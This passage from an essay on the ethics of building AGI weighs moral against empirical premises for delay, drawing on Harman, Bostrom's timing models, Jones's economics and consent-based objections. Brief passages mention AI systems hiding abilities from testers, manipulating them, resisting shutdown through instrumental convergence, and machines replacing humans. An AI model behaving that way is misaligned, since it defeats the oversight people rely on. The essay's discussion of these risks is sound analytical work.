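This is too easy, however, as Ayer discovered. In 1936 he counted a statement as factual if it yielded a new observation when combined with other premises. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that this rule admitted every statement, and in 1946 Ayer conceded the point with a deliberately nonsensical example. The premises "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together imply that this is white. Ayer tightened the rule, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that almost any statement could still meet it.

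We therefore need an independent reason to believe the added premises. For the bowling ball, we can measure the building. For Ruth, we could look at her past behavior, and might find that she always refuses to do what she *thinks* is wrong. But then, as in the landlady's house, we are predicting from what somebody believes, not from whether building AGI really is wrong.

Gilbert Harman turned this thought into a general argument in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). You come round a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You see at once that this is wrong, without having to work it out. Harman compared this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton". We have to suppose that there was a proton in order to explain what the physicist saw. But we can explain your reaction by the children, the fire, the cat and your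 upbringing. We don't seem to need to also suppose that burning the cat was wrong, because, Harman thought, you would have reacted the same way whether it was or not.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that we often use moral facts to explain things. We think Hitler was morally depraved because of what he did, and he did it partly because he was depraved. If he hadn't been, he would have acted differently and we wouldn't think he was depraved, just as the physicist would have seen no trail without a proton. Sturgeon applied the same reasoning to the cat. For the act not to have been wrong, something else about it would have had to be different. Perhaps the cat would have felt no pain, in which case you might well have reacted differently.

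Harman imagined taking away the wrongness and leaving everything else as it was. Sturgeon denied that this is possible, because he thought the wrongness consisted in facts such as the cat's agony. Their dispute therefore depends on what we mean by "wrong". If wrongness is a natural fact, it can explain things as well as other natural facts do. Harman's argument is hard to answer if wrongness is instead an extra, non-natural property of the kind Moore described.

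Harman also replied that a person who thought moral facts were mere by-products could accept everything Sturgeon said about what would have happened if those facts had been different. Suppose a tree falls on a greenhouse on a sunny day. If the tree's shadow hadn't swept across the lawn, the greenhouse would still be standing, but the shadow didn't break the glass.

A forecaster can use moral claims before philosophers settle this question. If she hears that a laboratory's directors are reckless, she has some idea of what to expect from them. It would help her more to know that they cut three months of testing to beat a rival, but she may not be able to find that out. Moral words can therefore help people predict, as rough summaries of ordinary facts, even if those facts alone explain what happens.

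Joshua Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, applied the same kind of explanation to a whole institution, slavery. As Michael Blake (2012) sets out the argument in his review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, slavery was unjust because it was opposed to the slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Those facts also made it hard to sustain, because slaves resisted, which was costly for their owners, and other people came to oppose the practice on moral grounds. Cohen concludes that the injustice of slavery is part of why it ended.

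Someone who agrees with Harman will say that suffering and resistance explain all of this, and that "injustice" is only a name we give them afterwards. But if injustice consists in treating people in ways that damage such basic interests, the suffering and the injustice aren't competing explanations.

Blake also thought that injustice lasts longer than Cohen supposed, because people are good at persuading themselves that an unjust arrangement is just. Their excuses eventually failed for slavery, but they may not fail everywhere. Blake considered economic inequality in the United States unjust, and saw many of the people it hurt voting to keep it. He worried that knowing an institution is unjust may tell us almost nothing about how long it will survive. He also questioned how completely slavery ended, since white Southerners brought back many of its most repugnant features under Jim Crow,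 the system of racial segregation that followed the withdrawal of federal troops.

If Cohen is right, "building AGI now is wrong" predicts that people whose interests the builders override will push back. This is a weak prediction. American slavery lasted more than two centuries even though slaves lived with the injustice every day and knew who was responsible. People whom AGI endangers may notice nothing until the harm is done, and resistance that takes generations to succeed would come too late to prevent it.

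The argument that moral beliefs are idle therefore fails against most of what objectors say. Its first premise is false of any belief that someone needs in order to choose, and its second is false if wrongness is a natural fact. But the argument does succeed against someone who thinks that saying "it's wrong" gives a reason to expect disaster.

### Doing without "should"

One way to catch that mistake is to taboo the moral word, which means banning it for a while and seeing what can replace it. The term comes from the party game in which players must describe something without naming it.

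Muehlhauser, in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), began with the same falling tree. If "sound" means vibrations in the air, the tree makes one. If it means something somebody hears, it doesn't, and there is no need to argue over which definition is correct. He proposed treating moral words the same way, by asking what the speaker means and then answering that question. The neuroscientist Sam Harris uses "better" for whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. Muehlhauser answered that, in this sense, the evidence suggests a Northern European welfare state is better than religious totalitarianism. The theologian Bill Craig uses "ought" for what a just and loving God approves of. Muehlhauser, who doesn't believe in God, answered that this definition doesn't refer to anything real. Spelling out what a moral word means can therefore also reveal a disagreement that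 was unclear before.

John Wentworth meant the technique for private thinking. In *Exercise* (2021), he suggested that people who catch themselves thinking they should do something replace that thought with "I like it", "it is useful for this purpose" or "it has this consequence". He wanted to find moral judgements that had slipped into predictions. In his example, a reviewer of the PlayStation 5 during the pandemic listed mass unemployment, a health system the reviewer called evil and a broken government, and concluded that many people wouldn't be able to buy the console, which then sold out. Without the condemnation, only the unemployment had much to do with sales, and the reviewer had exaggerated it.

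People also reason this way about AGI. "The companies are greedy, so what they build will be dangerous" sounds like a forecast, and so does "the founders are decent people, so it will be fine". To make the first argument without the word "greedy", someone would need a claim like "companies that fear losing a race test their products less", which may be true and which they could check. The second argument may have no support left once "decent" is removed.

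"Building AGI now is wrong" can become several plainer sentences:

- "If companies build AGI in the next few years, people will probably die who would have lived if they had waited." This could turn out to be false.
- "I don't want them to build it now, and I would give up the benefits to stop them." This is about the speaker, and her friends can judge it by what she actually gives up.
- "Most people accept a rule against endangering strangers without asking them, and building AGI now breaks that rule." A survey could test the first half. The second half depends on what the rule covers.
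- "Don't build it, and don't help anyone who does." This can't be false. Her listeners can only comply or refuse.

An objector may mean all four. If she does, and learns that a particular engineer accepts the rule but doubts the forecast, she can stop arguing with him about ethics.

Critics think that rewriting a moral claim as a prediction can leave out part of its meaning, as Wentworth's own example shows. In 2010 New York chose at random which homeless applicants could join a programme called Homebase, and tracked those it turned away as a control group. The programme was already helping as many people as it could. Scott Stringer, the Manhattan borough president, said that the city should stop the experiment immediately and not make guinea pigs of its most vulnerable people. Wentworth rewrote this as "immediately stopping this experiment would ____ for the homeless", and thought that nothing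 could go in the blank. But only a consequence can fill that blank. If Stringer's complaint was that the city was using people without their agreement, he could have said so without using "should", and it still would not have fit Wentworth's sentence. Anyone who looks only for consequences will also miss the readiness objection whenever it is a complaint about consent.

Nate Soares advises people never to do anything merely because they "should". In *Not because you should*, he quotes a reader who pointed out that "if I do this, I will achieve that" leaves out part of "I should do this", namely that the speaker wants the result enough to act and that this is the best of her options. Will Sawin makes the broader claim in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* that some statements about what people should do don't reduce by definition to statements about the physical world. Muehlhauser had written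 that he quickly loses interest in talk that isn't about what is the case, but Sawin guessed that Muehlhauser's main interest was working out what to do.

Garfinkel noticed that people who reject "should" often go on to use it. They argue that nothing has authority over what you ought to do, and conclude that you should just do what you want. That doesn't follow, because the premise supports doing what you want no more than it supports doing the opposite.

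Muehlhauser accepted part of this. He called his method "austere" because it can't help someone who asks what is right but doesn't know exactly what she means by "right". He suspected that the definitions people stipulate never match what they really mean. He thought this was dangerous, because remaking the world according to our current best guess about what we want probably wouldn't give us what we want. He hoped that a better understanding of the brain would eventually show what people mean by such questions. Wentworth recommended doing the exercise only occasionally, and warned people not to give up on morality because of it.

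Replacing the word "wrong" also doesn't end the disagreement that made people use it. Suppose an objector and a laboratory director go through all the plainer sentences and agree on the odds, on what each of them wants and on which rules most people accept. They have no forecast left to argue about, but the objector still intends to stop the training run that the director plans to start.

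## Telling moral arguments for restraint from empirical ones

The objector and the laboratory director who agree on every forecast know that they are arguing about values. Most people who argue about AGI don't know whether they disagree about facts or values, because they state the two together. For example, someone who says "it's too dangerous to build now" is estimating the chance of a disaster and judging that chance too high.

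The usual argument for delay is easier to examine with its premises separated:

1. If people build AGI now, there is a probability p that it will kill everyone. (Empirical)
2. If they wait, they can build it later with a lower p. (Empirical)
3. It is wrong to take a risk above some threshold when waiting would lower it. (Moral)
4. p is above that threshold. (Both)
5. So it is wrong to build AGI now.

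Premise 4 compares a number people estimate with a number they choose, so two engineers who both put p at 10 per cent can still disagree about the premise.

### Two tests

A mother forbids her nineteen-year-old son to buy a motorbike because it is dangerous. Suppose he could prove that he would be as safe on it as on the bus. If she then let him buy it, she was objecting to the danger. If she still refused, she had some other reason, which accident statistics don't address.

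We can test any argument for delaying AGI by changing the facts while keeping the values. If an objector would let the companies go ahead with p at one in a billion, her objection depends on p.

The other test keeps the facts and changes the values. Suppose p is still 10 per cent, but the person deciding has a year to live, cares only about his own survival, and could be saved only by a medicine that AGI might invent. He would tell the companies to hurry. So the case for delay also depends on whose interests count and for how much.

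Most arguments for delay depend on both moral and empirical premises, and fail if either kind is changed. But if someone would oppose AGI whatever the facts were, her objection is purely moral. And if the probability of catastrophe were close to 100 per cent, as Yudkowsky believes, almost nobody's values would favour building AGI, so people who disagreed about whether to build it would nearly always be disagreeing about the facts.

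Asking people to suppose different facts is a less reliable test than it looks, because they may not believe the supposition. An objector who is told to suppose that AGI is safe may be thinking that a company would tell her exactly that.

The tests also work on less familiar arguments. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) pointed out that humans have existed for only about 300,000 years and already risk causing their own extinction, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence. He concluded that general intelligence may not be worth much in the long run, even in a machine that does what people want, and that this uncertainty gives people a duty to be cautious about building more of it.

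Klotz draws a moral duty from empirical dates by measuring success by how long a lineage lasts, which he acknowledges is a choice. Someone who would rather live seventy years as a human than belong to an ancient lineage of crabs can accept all his dates and reject his conclusion. The empirical part is also weaker than it looks, because he compares one intelligent species with lineages he picked for having lasted, leaving out the many unintelligent animals that died out.

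### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows how much depends on values even when p is high. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a man who puts down the revolver will be fine. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

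He took a person-affecting view, on which outcomes are good or bad depending on how they affect particular people, here those now alive. On an impersonal view, the lives of all possible future beings count too.

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that chance for good could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007). Bostrom supposed that superintelligence would do this for everyone, unless it killed them all at once. If the risk of that is x, launching immediately raises life expectancy when

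(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be one third, because (1 − x) × 60 is greater than 40 only when x is below that.

The limit dropped from 97 per cent to 33 because of a change in one factual assumption, how much medicine a superintelligence could deliver. But the calculation also has a moral premise, that people should prefer whatever gives them the most years of life on average. At a risk of 96 per cent, the average rises from 40 years to 56, but only because of a 1 in 25 chance of an enormously long life. In the other 24 cases, everyone dies the same day. A person can understand this average and still reject it as a reason to take the risk.

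### How long to wait

So far the choice has been between now and never. Bostrom's main model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent, and each year researchers remove a tenth of whatever risk remains. In the first year they remove about 5 percentage points. But with 40 years left on average, each person has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and half of those who die would have survived a launch. So a year's delay lowers each person's chance of reaching the long life by about 1.25 percentage points, because they might die first, and raises it by about 5, because the launch is safer, which means people should wait.

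Later on, a tenth of the remaining risk is a much smaller number, and eventually a year of waiting costs more than it saves. By Bostrom's formula, this happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines, which is about 0.105 when researchers remove a tenth of the risk each year. The answer is 19 per cent, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level.

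| Share of the risk that researchers remove each year | Launch once the risk is no higher than | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

Very slow and very fast progress on safety therefore both favour an early launch. If researchers remove only 1% of the risk each year, more people die during the wait than the extra safety saves. If they remove nearly all of it in a year, waiting much longer adds little safety. Long delays make sense only when progress falls between these extremes, and even then they are shorter than many objectors would expect. When the initial chance of extinction is 50%, the formula always gives a delay of less than ten years.

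It also leads to launches that most people would find appalling. The patient people in the middle of the table wait 9.4 years, then launch despite a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Small changes in values can greatly change the best launch date. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a hundredth each year. If people care equally about all the years of their lives, they should launch at once. If they care 3 per cent less about each successive year, they should wait 29.1 years, because the distant centuries that superintelligence might give them now count for little. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once. And if each extra year of good life is worth slightly less to them than the one before, they should wait 4.4 years.

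How good life would be after AGI is partly an empirical question, but a person couldn't learn from any experiment on an AI system how much she ought to care about being alive in the year 2300.

Bostrom also supposed that researchers would progress fastest just after AGI became possible, when they could finally study the real system. On that assumption, people should often hurry to that point and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. The assumption is empirical, and so is his long list of ways a pause could go wrong. Like Karnofsky, he worried that work would move to other countries. He also worried that it might move into secret or military programmes, or that the institutions enforcing a ban might become tyrannical. If he is right about these dangers, premise 2 could be true of a perfect pause but false of the one governments would actually impose. He did not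 think the models by themselves supported any particular policy.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that if people could one day settle the galaxies in our part of the universe, every second of delay would mean losing more than 10²⁹ potential lives. On his most cautious assumptions, the loss would be 10¹⁴ lives per second, still more than a thousand times the number of people on Earth.

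This is a stronger reason to prevent extinction than to hurry, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would waste only 1 per cent of a billion years, while extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom therefore concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts all possible lives equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

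Suppose everyone agrees that p is 10 per cent today and that ten years of work would reduce it to 9 per cent. On the impersonal view, people should obviously wait, since they give up ten years and gain the equivalent of ten million years. On the person-affecting view, using Bostrom's figures from 2026, people who launch today can expect about 1,260 more years of life on average. If they wait, more than a fifth will die before the launch, and the average falls to about 1,000 years, so they shouldn't wait. The two sides agree about every fact in the example, including p.

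Neither view matches what most people think. Taking the impersonal calculation literally would mean letting hundreds of thousands of generations die of preventable diseases to gain one percentage point of safety, while someone who took the other view literally wouldn't mind if humanity ended, as long as everyone now alive had a long and pleasant life first.

### How much a richer life is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asked a similar question: when should people stop using a technology that makes them rich but might kill them? Stanford GSB, the business school where he teaches, explained his work with an example in which AI brings very fast growth and a 1 per cent chance each year of ending the world.

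Suppose incomes grow by 10 per cent a year and people can switch the AI off at any time and keep what they have gained. When they should do so depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of income makes them better off by the same amount (economists call this log utility), they should run the AI for about 40 years. By then they would be roughly 55 times richer, but would have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction.

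Now suppose that each doubling of consumption is worth only half as much as the one before, which economists describe as a risk aversion coefficient of 2. People should then stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of around 4 per cent. The benefits of wealth are now limited, and people who are already comfortable have little left to gain, but they would still lose everything in an extinction. Jones found that at a coefficient of 2 or more, people should be quite conservative about trading extra consumption against existential risk.

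Bostrom noted that people in Jones's models should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years.

Economists can estimate risk aversion from how people behave, but people differ, so deciding whose caution to use when everyone faces the same gamble requires a moral judgment. Bostrom pointed out that few people would flip a coin to double their remaining lifespan if losing meant immediate death. Yet he used a risk-aversion coefficient of only 0.26 for years of life, a typical value from health economics.

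Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, also found that in most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI could be justified even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Jones estimated that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

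This weakens the link between valuing present lives and wanting to rush. If money speeds up safety research, people can have a shorter delay and a lower risk when the delay ends, though they will still age while they wait.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to both its facts and its values. One complained that existing people want more than healthy years. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that caring about one's children favours waiting, but caring about one's parents favours hurrying. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end belonged in an impersonal analysis, which he had set aside.

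Another reader said that Bostrom's moral framework determined the answer in advance. If only people now alive matter and only AI can save them, of course they should gamble on AI. By the same reasoning, the reader argued, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on whatever slim hope of immortality it had. Bostrom answered that he would not defend this person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thought it might be one component of a better view, and he said philosophers often work out what follows from a position they don't fully hold.

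That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the complaint about his wording is fair, because he concluded that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" without adding "if only people now alive matter".

The most uncomfortable objection arose from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom wrote that p could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. A critic pointed out that the simple model then gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and the certainty of killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, since it may leave nobody alive.

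Bostrom replied that 97 per cent is only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that people might have reasons to treat killing part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance. He may be right, but those reasons are moral premises that the model leaves out.

The statistician Olle Häggström was harsher. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that Bostrom said nothing about whether people would consent to the gamble. He also thought that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of a thousand years, and wouldn't say 95 per cent, or 20, or even 1.

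In 2013, Bostrom argued on impersonal grounds that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred million lives. Haggstrom wrote that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took that literally, and he now feels this even more strongly about the new calculation. He sees AI as a serious threat and cares about future generations, so the two calculations give him reasons for opposite conclusions, and he doesn't want officials to act on either.

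Other objections concern the facts. One reader noted that Bostrom considered only death, ordinary life and very long life, but that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everybody else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of misery are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of the risk of servitude lowers the 97 per cent limit by two points.

Others questioned whether superintelligence was the only way to extend life. If doctors learned to slow ageing without it, or to preserve the dying until a cure existed, far fewer lives would be lost by waiting. Bostrom agreed that people should then wait longer. For example, he said that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to delay AGI for fifty years. So someone who accepts his values and wants AGI delayed has a good reason to fund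 research on ageing.

### If machines took our place

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, argues that even the impersonal case for delay leaves out a premise. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but AI systems that killed or replaced us might settle them, and their lives might be worth living. He thinks that people who use the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* to argue for delaying AI assume, usually without saying so, that a civilisation of machines would be worth little. He suspects that their real concern is the survival of the human species, which utilitarians have no special reason to value.

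Barnett thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people who died. But that is a person-affecting reason to avoid it, and people who hold such reasons also want medicines soon. He concludes that they should favour faster development unless they think the risk is high or are unusually averse to it.

Whether AI systems would be conscious and what they would want are largely empirical questions, but whether a future without humans could be as good as one with them is a moral question. One reader of Barnett's essay said that he simply valued human civilisation more, and was happy to admit it. Another thought that AI systems probably wouldn't care about what people care about, so a universe they controlled would be worse by human standards. Barnett replied that this assumed human standards were important, which was what he was questioning.

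But his argument works only if machines would be very good successors. If their civilisation would be worth half as much as ours, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would justify a delay of five million years instead of ten million. Even if theirs were worth 99.9 per cent as much, the same reduction would justify a delay of ten thousand years. A utilitarian should stop favouring delay only if the two futures were almost exactly equal in value, or the machines' was better.

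Barnett might say that this is roughly his position, since he thinks a machine civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours, and that nobody has the evidence to say which. If he is right, a utilitarian cannot tell whether preventing a takeover does good or harm in the long run. That would remove the impersonal case for delay without creating one for haste.

### People who dispute p

Many people who want AI development to continue accept the threshold but think p is tiny. An article in the magazine Persuasion, replying to a call for an international treaty banning superintelligence, disputed the risk estimate on three points. It argued that intelligence is a subjective judgment, more like beauty than like a quantity that machines could have more of than people do. It said that self-improving software would reach a limit, as nearly all processes do. It also dismissed as preposterous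 the idea that machines would develop their own goals and decide to exterminate us.

These are nearly all empirical claims, and some affect p more than others. Even if intelligence isn't one measurable quantity, a system could be better than people at planning, persuasion and writing software, and those abilities are enough to worry about. Self-improvement surely has a limit, but that would reassure us only if the limit were near the human level, and we can't infer where it is from the general rule that processes level off. The claim about goals matters most. If AI systems never pursued anything their users hadn't asked for, much of the danger would disappear, although people could still ask for terrible things.

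The author also wants governments to set standards for the more powerful systems and test them before approval, so he evidently thinks that not every risk is acceptable. If he came to believe p was 20 per cent, he might well join the people he is criticising. Telling him that human life is valuable would be pointless, since nothing in his article suggests he doubts it.

### What people disagree about

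In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an attempt to find out why informed people gave such different values of p. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups, experts who were worried about AI and sceptics. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

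They discussed the question at length, and neither side changed its view much. They also looked for events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. The disagreement was empirical, but several years of evidence seemed unlikely to settle it.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40. They seem to have disagreed more about how soon AI could go badly wrong than about whether it could.

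The institute chose people who disagreed about p, so the study can't show how often people disagree about the threshold instead. The forecasts also record only what those 22 people thought in 2023.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. This too is mostly a disagreement about facts. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, but people may also read the arguments because they are already worried. Of the experts surveyed, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned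 about catastrophic risks.

### "No matter the benefits"

Experts on AI risk are used to arguing about probabilities, but the public may not think about new technologies that way. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans for *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016) and found that 64 per cent opposed genetically modified food. Of the opponents, 71 per cent, or 45 per cent of the whole sample, agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were more disgusted than others by the thought of people eating it. The researchers concluded that evidence about safety would not change many opponents' minds.

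Respondents who meant what they said would stay opposed whatever the facts turned out to be, but people don't always mean "no matter what" literally. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that people who called a value absolute often relented after thinking about counterexamples. Edward Royzman, Corey Cusimano and colleagues later argued in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020) that the opponents were mostly worried about consequences. Someone who thinks modified maize is poisonous may say she opposes it "whatever the risks and benefits" because she can't take seriously a request to imagine it is harmless.

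Anyone who puts the same question to people who object to AGI should therefore follow it with a specific case, such as an AGI that has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing serious harm and is certain to cure childhood leukaemia. Respondents should assume that they have checked the evidence themselves and believe it. Some who had said "never" would probably agree to build it. Those who still refused might value a world in which people do their own thinking, or might deny that any company has the right to decide for everyone else. A laboratory couldn't answer these objections by offering a better safety record.

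## Risk imposed without consent, and other objections that do not rest only on the odds

A company that builds AGI may endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Many objectors think this would be wrong even if the expected benefits outweighed the risk, much as it is wrong to invest a neighbour's savings without asking him, however well the investment does.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström thought that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had even more reason to hold back when he was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025, because nobody knew the odds, eight billion lives were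 at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he was putting at risk.

The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, because a product that helps millions of people is worth far more than five minutes, as Häggström admits. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and the catastrophe he feared did not follow. But a driver who clears the gap has still gambled with his passengers' lives, so a safe landing doesn't answer the complaint, which runs as follows:

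1. Building AGI exposes everyone to a serious risk of death. (Empirical)
2. Most of those people have not agreed to it. (Empirical)
3. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement. (Moral)
4. So it is wrong to build AGI.

The obvious objection to requiring consent is that drivers and power companies impose risks on others without it every day. The World Health Organization estimates that road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, roughly one death in fifty. Many of them are pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. If everyone could veto every risk that others impose on them, nobody could drive to work.

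Häggström accepts much of this. He wouldn't mind a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, and he thinks that anyone who crosses a street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He also takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Patients who give informed consent to an operation can also refuse it. If everyone affected by a large engineering project could refuse it, no such project would go ahead, but if they can't refuse, they aren't giving informed consent.

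So Häggström asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That is more practical, but elections are national. Even if Americans debated the risk thoroughly and voted to go ahead, Bolivians would have had no vote.

### What each person could reject

Contractualists try to say which risks people may impose on others, without giving anyone a veto. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two limits on reasonable rejection. People can object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints never add up to a large one. And nobody can reasonably reject a rule if every alternative would burden someone else much more. For example, it is wrong to kill Bob to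 spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as Bob's.

Risks are harder to judge because nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. Suppose that parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes, and that ten million people who never fly live under the flight paths. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by a falling part over a lifetime. Contractualists disagree about whether to consider these people's complaints before or after we know who is injured.

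If we judge beforehand (*ex ante*), each of ten million people can complain only of a tiny risk of being injured by debris. Passengers would lose more by giving up flying, so flying is allowed. If we judge by the expected result (*ex post*), we count the roughly ten people whom debris will injure. We don't know who they will be, but each will have a complaint as large as the injury, and losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday. On this view flying is wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford objected that the view would also rule out much of ordinary life.

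Rahul Kumar, who judges an act by the risk people face beforehand, would permit flying as long as airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. Endörfer doubts that views like Kumar's can explain the compensation owed. In his example, falling debris costs Jeb, an Amish farmer, his left arm. If Jeb could complain only about a one-in-a-million risk, the airline would seem to owe him about a millionth of what an arm is worth. Endörfer thinks that judging by the expected result avoids this callous conclusion, and needn't forbid as much as critics suppose if victims can claim proper compensation.

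AGI differs from falling debris because it might kill everyone at once. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. His rough guide is that this happens when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*. The guide works for debris, which strikes people separately. But if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies, even though the expected number of deaths is 800 million. The harm therefore isn't foreseeable in his sense, and he concedes that even contractualists on his side might discount it by its probability.

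On AGI, the two camps may therefore both compare each person's 10 per cent chance of death with what somebody would lose by going without AGI. That chance is a hundred thousand times as high as Jeb's, which was a chance only of injury. A company could hardly defend imposing such a risk by pointing out that people accept the risk from aeroplanes.

Contractualists who refuse to add up different people's complaints cannot use the number of deaths to argue that killing eight billion people is worse than killing one, so scale matters less here than one might expect. Most people do think the larger number makes it worse, but that view relies on another moral premise.

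Irreversibility doesn't settle the question either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the most dangerous work until people can do it safely, partly because the hardest problems of control may appear only when humanity could no longer recover from failure. Every road death is irreversible for the person who dies, but extinction would also leave nobody to compensate and nobody to write better rules afterwards. Kumar's second condition would be impossible to meet, so any justification would have to rest on his first, due care, alone. Yet extinction would be just as irreversible at odds of 10⁻³⁰, and nobody should worry about a risk that small.

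Häggström thinks no company can show due care yet. Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations a system will face, and a capable system might hide its abilities from them. They also have to run the system to test it, so it could manipulate them before they learn that it can. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release anything, and warns that even a small risk would add up if every company took it with every release. Klotz also puts the burden of proof on developers, and adds that this doesn't amount to a ban.

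This argument for restraint would no longer apply if developers reduced the risk to the level people face in ordinary life, or if people accepted it through a fair procedure. It is therefore an objection about readiness, which could be either technical or procedural. The exception is the version that requires every person to agree, because that will never happen.

### A safe machine that nobody asked for

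An essay on the forum LessWrong, written in the spring of 2023 just after Yudkowsky's article in TIME, extends the complaint to AGI that works exactly as its makers intend. The argument of *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* has three premises:

1. Whoever first builds a powerful AGI could remake the world according to their own values. (Empirical)
2. Billions of people would have had no say in this, and many would hate the result. (Empirical)
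3. It is wrong to remake people's lives without their agreement, even if they end up better off. (Moral)

The writer, who is short-sighted, imagines someone grabbing him in a dark alley, drugging him and correcting his eyesight with a laser. Even if the operation went perfectly, he would have lost the chance to decide for himself, and he counts that as a harm.

He then asks you to imagine that you are about to press a big red button that will launch an obedient AGI. First, all eight billion people on Earth file past you. Each person learns what the button does and gets a gun, and can stop you only by shooting you. He guesses that you would be dead before the hundredth person. Some people don't want work or death to be abolished, and many people in history have risked their lives for beliefs like these.

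In this scene, everyone has a veto again. The same queue would soon have stopped the inventors of the contraceptive pill too. The writer concedes that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention.

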